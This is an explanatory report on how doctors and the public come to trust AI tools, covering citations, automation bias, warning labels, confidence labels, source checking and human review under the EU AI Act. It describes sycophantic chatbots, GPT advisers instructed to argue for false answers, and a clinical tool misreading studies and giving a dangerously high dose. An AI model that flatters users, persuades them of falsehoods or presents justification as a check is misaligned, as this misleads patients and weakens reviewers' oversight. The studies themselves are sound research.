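Other figures suggest that many doctors still use general models. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* describes a survey in which 83% of physicians used ChatGPT, 50% used Gemini and 36% used OpenEvidence. The ChatGPT figure may include versions made for clinicians, and doctors who use a tool may not use it often, but many must be using both general and specialised tools.

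OpenEvidence also says that a majority of US physicians use its product on an average day, which seems unlikely. The country has roughly a million physicians, so about 500,000 would have to use it each day, equal to nine in ten of the physicians in the *JAMA* study.

### Linked sources

Doctors have good reason to choose a tool that links to its sources, because the links let them check its answers. But links may also raise trust among people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 people recruited online. Participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations.

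ChatGPT wrote all the answers before the researchers searched Google for web pages that matched them, so the citations can't have made the answers more accurate. For some participants, the researchers replaced the matching links with random ones from other people's questions.

Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Participants could check a citation by hovering over it to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (just under 10%), and more than half of those who saw citations never did it.

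People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because checking exposed bad links or because they checked answers they already doubted. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An irrelevant citation therefore seems to raise trust only if people don't check it, although this is based on few checked answers.

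Doctors probably check AI answers more often than people paid two dollars to take an online survey. But one GP told Sermo, a network for physicians, that they verify OpenEvidence's answers "if I am suspicious". Checking only when suspicious won't catch an error that looks plausible and cites a respectable journal.

OpenEvidence does make such errors. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, found that the tool avoided inventing citations but sometimes misinterpreted the sources it cited. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which OpenEvidence misread research and gave a dangerously high drug dose. In an editorial published with the *JAMA* study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warn that a citation is not validation. In Jeannot's summary of their point, the source may not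 even apply to the patient.

The review also found that OpenEvidence often reinforced doctors' decisions rather than changing them. Confirmation is useful, and a tool whose answers keep matching a doctor's own will seem accurate. But doctors who mostly ask about decisions they already have right learn little about how the tool performs when they are wrong or don't know the answer.

The names of the sources can add to this impression. PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians* lists the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* among OpenEvidence's sources. That is good evidence of the collection's quality, but a doctor who doesn't open the articles is judging the answer's accuracy by the journals' reputations.

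### Privacy, approval and liability

Privacy is a good reason to choose a tool, even though it has nothing to do with accuracy. Physicians named patient privacy as one of their top concerns in the American Medical Association's survey report *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. OpenEvidence advertises a "secure, HIPAA-compliant environment" (HIPAA is the US law that protects health information). If that claim is true, a doctor who needs to describe a patient has a reason to prefer OpenEvidence to a personal ChatGPT account, much as people at the German university had a reason to prefer the university's chatbot.

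Privacy depends on the contract and how an institution runs the system, not on whether the tool is specialised. NYU Langone, for example, gave its staff a private version of GPT, a general-purpose model. Privacy also depends on the country. Jeannot tells Swiss doctors never to enter into OpenEvidence any data that could identify a patient.

An employer's approval is good evidence that a tool is accurate if the employer tested it on its own cases, but not if it checked only security and cost. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that doctors often bypass IT gatekeepers to use AI in clinical care, so approval probably doesn't explain much of OpenEvidence's early growth. Approval could matter more as hospitals take up the free integration. Doctors may then assume that someone has tested the tool, even if their hospital adopted it because it was free and already popular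 with doctors.

Doctors may also expect a medical tool to be easier to defend than ChatGPT if a patient comes to harm, though there is little direct evidence that this affects their choices. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* cites earlier research suggesting that people sometimes rely on AI they don't trust because it lets them shift accountability for mistakes. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, so doctors can't count on shifting accountability this way. A specialised tool might still be easier to defend if a doctor could point to good evidence of its accuracy, but the defence would then depend on the tool's accuracy rather than its specialisation.

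### Price and time

OpenEvidence is free to verified clinicians, including its hands-free voice mode. Price is a good reason to choose between tools of similar quality, but a free tool's popularity is weaker evidence of its accuracy because users haven't had to decide whether its answers are worth paying for. ChatGPT also has a free version, so price can't be the only reason clinicians choose OpenEvidence over it.

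Saving time may matter more. Joel Gordon, a family physician, says in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* that every patient's chart is now as long as *Moby Dick*, and that emergency doctors have only minutes to go through one. In Sermo's poll, 24% of physicians said OpenEvidence saves time, and 13% called it too new or untested.

Speed can justify using a slightly less accurate tool, especially if the doctor would otherwise look nothing up. But the best argument for linked sources is that doctors can use them to check the answer, and a doctor who chooses a tool because they have 30 seconds to spare won't spend five minutes reading the article it cites. Doctors who say they chose a tool for both its speed and its sources may be getting quick answers that only appear to have been checked.

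### Relying on a source without trusting it most

People don't always turn to the source they trust most. The eight computer science graduate students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. In the study, they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering, some of which contained errors. One student said AI makes mistakes, but they could check its answers privately without anyone judging them, so "I use it way more than I probably should". Another called it terrible at maths but their only option when stuck at two in the morning.

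Eight students are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts instead of observing them. But a junior doctor on a night shift may be in much the same position. They might trust a senior cardiologist more than OpenEvidence and still use OpenEvidence, because they can do so without waking anyone or worrying about being judged. This would fit the *JAMA* finding that doctors within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers, though younger doctors may simply be more comfortable with new software. The students also said that citations would make them less hesitant to trust AI over human experts, which is worrying if they would check them as rarely as Ding and colleagues' participants did.

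General models are also private and always available, and the public already trusts them a fair amount. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Each person rated their trust in information from AI chatbots and five other sources on two of six subjects.

| Subject | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
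| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

In a survey by Enock and Margetts, about two thirds of people trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health and law, the two fields where companies have worked hardest to sell specialised assistants. This fits Landrum and colleagues' suggestion that people already assume general models are competent in medicine. The figures may be a little high, because participants came from an online platform and 93% of them had used a chatbot, well above other recent estimates. The survey had no questions about specialised tools, so it can't show whether people would trust those more.

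On health and law, people trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may still choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach, as the students did.

Use and trust were still closely related. Depending on the subject, the odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high among people who used them at least weekly as among everyone else. (If half of the others trusted chatbots, about 77% to 82% of the weekly users would.) This is consistent with the students' accounts, because people who use chatbots a lot may trust them more than other people do and still trust a doctor or lawyer more than a chatbot.

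So heavy use is some evidence of trust, but the survey can't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use. If use builds trust, people could come to trust a free and convenient tool a good deal without it being especially accurate, as long as they seldom notice its mistakes.

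## Do users notice when a tool is wrong, and what helps them?

Users often miss a tool's mistakes unless someone tells them the right answer or they check the tool's answer against a source. In one experiment, people followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times, because nobody had told them which answers were correct. General warnings slightly lower people's opinion of a system, but there is little evidence that they help people spot mistakes. Showing people the original source helps more, and wording that reflects the model's confidence might too.

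Most of this evidence comes from students and members of the public using general models. The experiments on professionals come from radiology, where a wrong suggestion from a specialised tool often led to a wrong reading.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size would be smoother. People in an earlier trial got only 47% of the questions right.

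Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation.

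The table shows how often the AI adviser won participants over in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

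People relied much less on an adviser with a bad record when they received feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The unhelpful adviser's apparent lead in the third experiment, 48% to 38%, could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.35).

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because the adviser had a harder case to argue on the last question. In the first two experiments, the participant felt unsure of that question, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, the participant had answered it correctly and with more confidence than any other question (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

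The 67% who followed the helpful adviser all gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Only 38% did so when they hadn't been told how good the adviser was, and with about 50 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be chance. Feedback taught people which adviser to trust, but it also made them more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake. Their behaviour was fairly reasonable, since the helpful adviser had already corrected them twice on questions they had felt sure about, but users can't tell from a good record which of the next answers is wrong.

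The argument itself also had an effect. Other participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint giving the supposed answer. In the last round, the hint persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of participants who had a conversation.

People noticed some of the errors. In the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, participants without feedback accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones, but they didn't hold the false ones against it later. Even people who recognised that an adviser was bad often followed it. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had sided with it in the last conversation. Lee and See described this gap between trust and reliance in people working with machinery.

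Being sure of an answer helped people resist a false argument. Jones and colleagues estimate that a true argument was about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed than a false one with people who were 50% confident, and about 17 points more likely with people who were 90% confident. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to who was right. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to mislead on it, while those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to mislead.

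These experiments probably make AI advice look more dangerous than it usually is. The researchers told the models to persuade people of falsehoods, whereas a medical or legal tool normally makes mistakes by accident. Participants also had no money or patient at stake, and the conversations were brief. But the main comparison, between having feedback and not having it, doesn't depend on how persuasive the adviser was overall.

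### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the AI from the start, though Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and gradually warm to a helpful adviser. In the fourth experiment, people followed GPT-5 in 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. After the helpful GPT-5 had given four correct answers, they followed it in 90% of disagreements, which was not a significant increase. Reliance started so high that a good record could barely raise it, so people mostly learned by losing trust after errors.

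If trust starts too high and falls only when people see errors, it will stay too high where they seldom see them. Suppose a user expects a tool to be right 90% of the time, but it is right only 70% of the time. The user holds this expectation as firmly as if they had seen 20 answers, 18 of them right. The table shows what the user should believe after 100 more answers, depending on what they find out.

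| What the user finds out | Right answers counted | Wrong answers counted | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 70 | 30 | 73% |
| Ten outcomes, typical of the rest | 7 | 3 | 83% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Three of the 30 errors, and assumes the rest were right | 97 | 3 | 96% |

The user in the last row is worst off, because they count each hidden error as a success, which makes the tool look better. Participants without feedback seem to have been closer to the third row, since their reliance did not steadily rise or fall. But they had only five conversations, and someone who uses a tool every day for a year has many more chances to mistake a hidden error for a success.

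Delay has a similar effect. A doctor who consults an assistant 20 times a day but learns each patient's outcome only after three months will have acted on about 1,200 answers before learning the first outcome. By then the company may have changed the model. The outcome may also be weak evidence of whether the answer was right, because patients can recover despite the wrong drug or get worse on the right one. Starting with low trust would be safer in such work, though people who refuse to use a reliable tool won't find out that it is reliable.

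### Judging an answer by how it reads

Users who don't learn the outcome can still look for signs of error in the answer. They seem to be bad at this, even though the model often contains useful information about how uncertain its answer is.

A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which researchers can use as a measure of confidence but users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this confidence with people's impressions. In the first part of the study, 122 people read answers and explanations from three older models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers then used AUC, the measure from the sepsis studies (0.5 would be guessing), to compare how well the models' confidence and people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

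| Model | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and most of the model's information about its own errors never reached them. In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence.

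Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. That result is less convincing because the researchers deliberately included many questions that were difficult for the models, which got only 50% to 55% right. Anyone who expected their usual accuracy would therefore have seemed overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people struggled to tell good answers from bad ones.

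People have the same trouble with medical advice. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and generated AI answers to them. Four practising doctors assessed the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In the first of three experiments, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

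Participants also rated the replies' validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The accurate AI answers scored higher than the doctors' replies, and the inaccurate ones scored about the same as the doctors'. Participants said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice, some of which was potentially harmful. They trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had supplied them.

The results don't show that people would trust a bad AI answer as much as a consultation. The doctors' replies were short forum posts, some garbled, and people found them a little harder to understand than the AI answers. The "low accuracy" group included answers that three of the four markers rated "maybe" and the fourth rated accurate. Even so, people who can't tell a doubtful AI answer from a doctor's reply have little protection if the AI answer is wrong.

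One experiment seems to contradict this. *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than…* (2024) reports a test in which 199 people answered three obscure questions, such as which country exports the most quartz. Each person received suggestions from either ChatGPT or the extracts that Google displays above its search results, and earned a small bonus only for right answers. People trusted and followed the two sources about equally.

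This is good evidence that ChatGPT's prose didn't increase participants' trust, at least for short answers to factual questions. It doesn't show that participants were right to trust either source as much as they did. The researchers also didn't tell participants which system they were seeing, so the experiment couldn't detect any effect of ChatGPT's name or of chatting with it. Its result on feedback agrees with that of Jones and colleagues. People who had just learned that a suggestion was wrong rated their trust at 4.20 out of 7, compared with 4.66 for those who learned that it was right.

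### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experts have knowledge that most of these participants lacked, so they should catch more errors. It is hard to say how many more, because few experiments have deliberately given experts wrong advice. The best known dates from 2023, before most doctors had used a chatbot at work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes this experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks.

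The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence, here the mammogram itself, shows that it is wrong. The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms.

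As in real use, a run of correct answers came before the errors in the experiment. But the test was harsher than real use because the simulated system gave wrong advice on 30% of the later cases. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion. Some of the drop may come from losing correct help on difficult cases, in addition to the harm from bad advice.

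*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers correctly called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number of correct readings fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

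Experience reduced the bias in both experiments, but their results differ on whether it can remove the bias completely. The brain-scan study is too small to settle this, since each group's result comes from 30 readings by about three people. Its task may also have been easier, because a false mark shows the reader exactly where to look, and an expert can recognise a harmless feature. If the AI had missed an aneurysm, the reader would have had to find it alone. The difficulty of noticing omissions matters for medical assistants too, because omissions made up most of the severe errors on the NOHARM benchmark.

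Experts can also trust AI too little. Five radiology societies warn in their joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, that doctors sometimes reject AI advice when they shouldn't. The doctors in NOHARM's randomised trial often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions. We therefore shouldn't assume that every professional needs to trust AI less.

Radiology tools mostly give a mark or a category, while assistants like OpenEvidence and CoCounsel give paragraphs of argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, confident language worsens automation bias, but the review found no study that had tested this directly. The difference between conversations and one-line hints in Jones and colleagues' experiment suggests that such language might have this effect.

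### Lowering trust or improving judgement

A remedy can reduce mistakes by making people more cautious about every answer, or by helping them work out which answers are wrong. These two effects can look the same in a study that measures only trust.

Suppose a tool gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of each. If a warning lowers acceptance to 70% of each, the user avoids four more wrong answers but also rejects 16 more right ones. A better remedy would leave acceptance of right answers at 90% and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 40%. Compared with having no remedy, the user would then avoid ten more wrong answers and reject no additional right ones.

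General caution can still be worthwhile. A hospital might be willing to recheck 16 good answers to stop four dangerous ones. But it would need to know it was making that trade, and it couldn't learn that from a fall in average trust. To find out whether a remedy improves judgement, researchers have to test it on both right and wrong answers.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Chatbots often flatter their users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In Jones and colleagues' data, an AI adviser that opened with flattery had about two and a half times the odds of winning the participant over, although the researchers hadn't assigned flattery at random. One proposed remedy is an on-screen warning, which legislators in some US states have considered for certain chatbots.

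Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warning labels with 2,610 people who had recently been in a dispute or could recall one. Each person discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw no banner above the chat. Others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being.

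The table gives effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference from the group without a banner divided by the spread of individual scores. A *d* of 0.2 is usually called small. With a *d* of 0.11, there is about a 53% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would trust the system less than a randomly chosen person who didn't.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning that also mentioned harm |
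|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The plain notice that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reliably change what they took away from the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

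The evidence for "no influence" is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People's belief that they had been in the right fell almost as much as their trust in the chatbot's performance, so the first fall could be real even though only the second was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to accept that a warning made no meaningful difference if the data ruled out a benefit of 0.15 or more. For the two stronger warnings, only one of the four results on influence met that standard. Any benefit was probably small.

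Everyone in the experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would help people tell bad advice from good. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the warning banner stayed the same throughout and didn't indicate which replies to question.

Making a disclaimer more prominent may not help much either. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and the others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. People then rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not significant.

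However, people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12, so the question evidently did not measure the disclaimer's effect. The study was also small and exploratory. Todkar suggests that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. One participant said something like this, but the ratings don't show that disclaimers increased trust. None of the passages was deliberately wrong, so the study did not test whether disclaimers help people catch errors.

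### Confidence labels

Unlike a general warning, which is the same for every answer, a confidence label can vary between answers, so in principle it can help users see which ones to doubt.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, where part of the work took place. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. For example, the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

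Participants saw a label or percentage showing high or low confidence, icons for sources, sources with confident or cautious wording, or no indicator. The type of indicator made little difference. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, the largest significant difference in trust between any two types was about 0.16 in Cohen's *d*. Many of the ratings were no different from those of people who saw no indicator.

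Whether the indicator showed high or low confidence mattered a little more. Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, these were the average ratings of accuracy on a five-point scale:

| Comparison | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 |
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |

A high-confidence indicator raised the rating by about as much as being right did. The researchers had assigned the indicators without regard to accuracy, so they raised ratings for right and wrong answers alike. If the two effects add up, as they appear to in the data, indicators that always matched the truth would have doubled the rating gap between right and wrong answers to about 0.3 points, and indicators that were always wrong would have removed it. How much a confidence label helps users therefore depends on the accuracy of the confidence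 estimate behind it, and even a perfect label might have had only a modest effect here.

Before the researchers revealed the right answer, participants trusted correct answers barely more than incorrect ones (*d* = 0.08). Afterwards the difference was very large (*d* = 1.94), and the type of indicator no longer mattered. Trust also fell further when people had seen a high-confidence indicator than a low-confidence one.

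The effects may be small partly because people interpret confidence differently. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Even an accurate estimate of "85% confident" could mislead that person.

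Steyvers and colleagues also examined how people judge a model's answers when the wording reflects its confidence. In their second experiment, the models' answers were worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". The researchers then reanalysed only the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three models, although the result comes from selected cases and not from a separate trial.

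People knew when to doubt the model, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most had no better answer. Across the experiments, when people went against the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Honest wording might help professionals more than it helped these participants, because a doctor or lawyer who learns that an answer is doubtful can look it up. Nobody has shown this yet, and it depends on how well the tool can estimate its own reliability in that field.

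### Checking the source

Many specialised tools offer a more direct remedy by letting users compare an answer with the document it came from. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this with 162 members of the public. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly taken from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

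One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. The third saw a second AI's explanation of why the answer was right or, sometimes, why it was wrong. The first three rows below are the study's averages. The last two are estimates based on those averages and assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
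|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and people who read the AI explanations were fastest, but they accepted well over half of the wrong answers. They were much worse at catching errors than people with the full article (*d* = 1.18), a far larger effect than any warning or confidence label produced. They also trusted the AI that had supplied the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for people with the full article.

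The paragraphs saved time without making people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With either the paragraphs or the full article, people accepted right answers about 65 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the AI explanation, the gap was only about 39 points. But the paragraphs seem to have made people more cautious than the full article did. They accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer.

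The best method depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm an error would do. Suppose the tool gets 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and people otherwise behave as they did in the experiment. Users of the AI explanation would reject about 18 correct answers and accept about 30 wrong ones. Users of the full article would reject about 86 correct answers and accept about 13 wrong ones. Users of the explanation would therefore make fewer mistakes in total but accept more wrong answers, which might be fine for a list of articles to read later, but not for drug doses.

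The AI explanation may have done so badly because Irons and colleagues told the second AI to justify the answer. But they told participants that it would check the answer and say whether it was right. An AI told to look for mistakes, or to argue both sides, might help more. The result is still a warning about any product that asks a model to explain its own answers, because users can mistake an explanation for a check.

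The three methods led to similar accuracy for simple facts such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people did better with the full article than with the AI explanation (*d* = 0.57). Doctors and lawyers often ask for summaries, so they may benefit more from opening the source than someone checking a single date or dose.

All of this depends on people looking at the supporting material. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from participants who seemed not to have used it, whereas most of Ding and colleagues' participants who saw citations never checked one. Showing the paragraph on screen removes a click, and people took about 13 seconds less per answer with it than with the full article. That could determine whether a doctor with 30 seconds to spare checks at all.

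## What does misplaced trust imply for the oversight of deployed tools?

In hospitals and law firms, the usual safeguard against an AI tool's errors is a professional who checks its output. How well this works depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often the professional notices. Trust affects how often they notice, so a hospital that buys a more accurate tool could end up with more errors if its staff check the new tool less.

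### The arithmetic of human review

If a tool gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of outputs still wrong after review is *e*(1 − *c*). The table compares two invented tools.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 outputs | 10 | 15 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 20% | 60% |
| Errors left after review | 8 | 6 |

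Tool A is more accurate but leaves more errors, because its reviewers trust it and seldom look closely.

The formula assumes that reviewers see every output, correct every error they catch and never spoil a right answer, and that all errors are equally harmful. The least realistic assumption is that reviewers never spoil a right answer, because suspicious reviewers also reject correct outputs. Suppose Tool B's reviewers reject 20% of its correct outputs, and Tool A's reject 2%. Someone then has to redo 26 of every 100 outputs from Tool B, compared with about four from Tool A. If the people redoing the work get more than about 9% of it wrong, Tool B ends up with more errors than Tool A after all.

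Tool B's advantage also depends on vigilant reviewers. If they caught only a quarter of its errors, about 11 would remain, and Tool A would be safer even if nobody checked its output. Where checking is already poor, a much more accurate tool will reduce errors even if reviewers stop paying attention.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, tested whether a better tool can lead to worse decisions. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from a survey that had measured each person's ability, so the recruiters' judgments could be checked. Some recruiters had no AI. Others received AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and were told how good their AI was.

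Recruiters whose tool was 75% accurate spent longer on each application than those whose tool was 85% accurate, and judged the candidates more accurately. But the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, not for the plain decision about whom to interview. Each group had only about 40 recruiters. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and recruiters with a perfect tool did best. This is suggestive evidence that a more accurate tool can make people less attentive, but it only weakly supports choosing a less accurate one.

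In Dell'Acqua's model, the effect arises because reviewers check an output only when their doubt about it outweighs the effort of checking. They check everything from a useless tool, and a perfect tool makes no errors, so errors get through only when the tool's quality is somewhere in between. The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, which makes the worse tool look better than it would in practice.

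When a tool makes fewer errors, reviewers may miss a larger share of them, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment where only 10% of items were targets, pooling more people's judgements made the problem worse. Majority votes have this effect when most people miss the target. If three reviewers each independently catch 40% of errors, a majority of them will catch only about 35%. If one objection is enough to send an output back, the three will catch about 78%, but they will also send back more correct outputs.

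### How many errors reviewers catch

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. At that rate, a tool with errors in 10% of its messages would still have errors in about 7% after review. The doctors caught omissions roughly as often as factual errors, which is some evidence that people don't find omissions especially hard to notice.

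Having another AI check the work may not help. The same paper found that AI judges were particularly bad at noticing omissions in clinical notes. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and taking several votes, but none made the judges good enough to use on individual notes.

People do better at some kinds of review than others. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond, if the claim meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked those requirements with an AI's help caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either the AI alone or people working without it. Checking one specific requirement at a time may have helped.

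*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, the cases where review matters most. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that relying too much on AI is often a rational way to save effort. A reviewer has good reason to skim if 95 of every 100 outputs are right and the manager counts only how many reviews get finished. The paper cites evidence that people over-rely less when they have to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. But deciding first takes longer, and a buyer who wanted the tool to save labour may be unwilling to pay for the extra time.

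### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on human review as one of its main safeguards for AI that it classes as high-risk, including systems used in hiring, credit assessment and many medical devices. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it.

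When AI identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each independently catches 40% of false matches, together they catch 64%. But two people with the same misplaced trust tend to miss the same errors, so the real figure would probably be lower.

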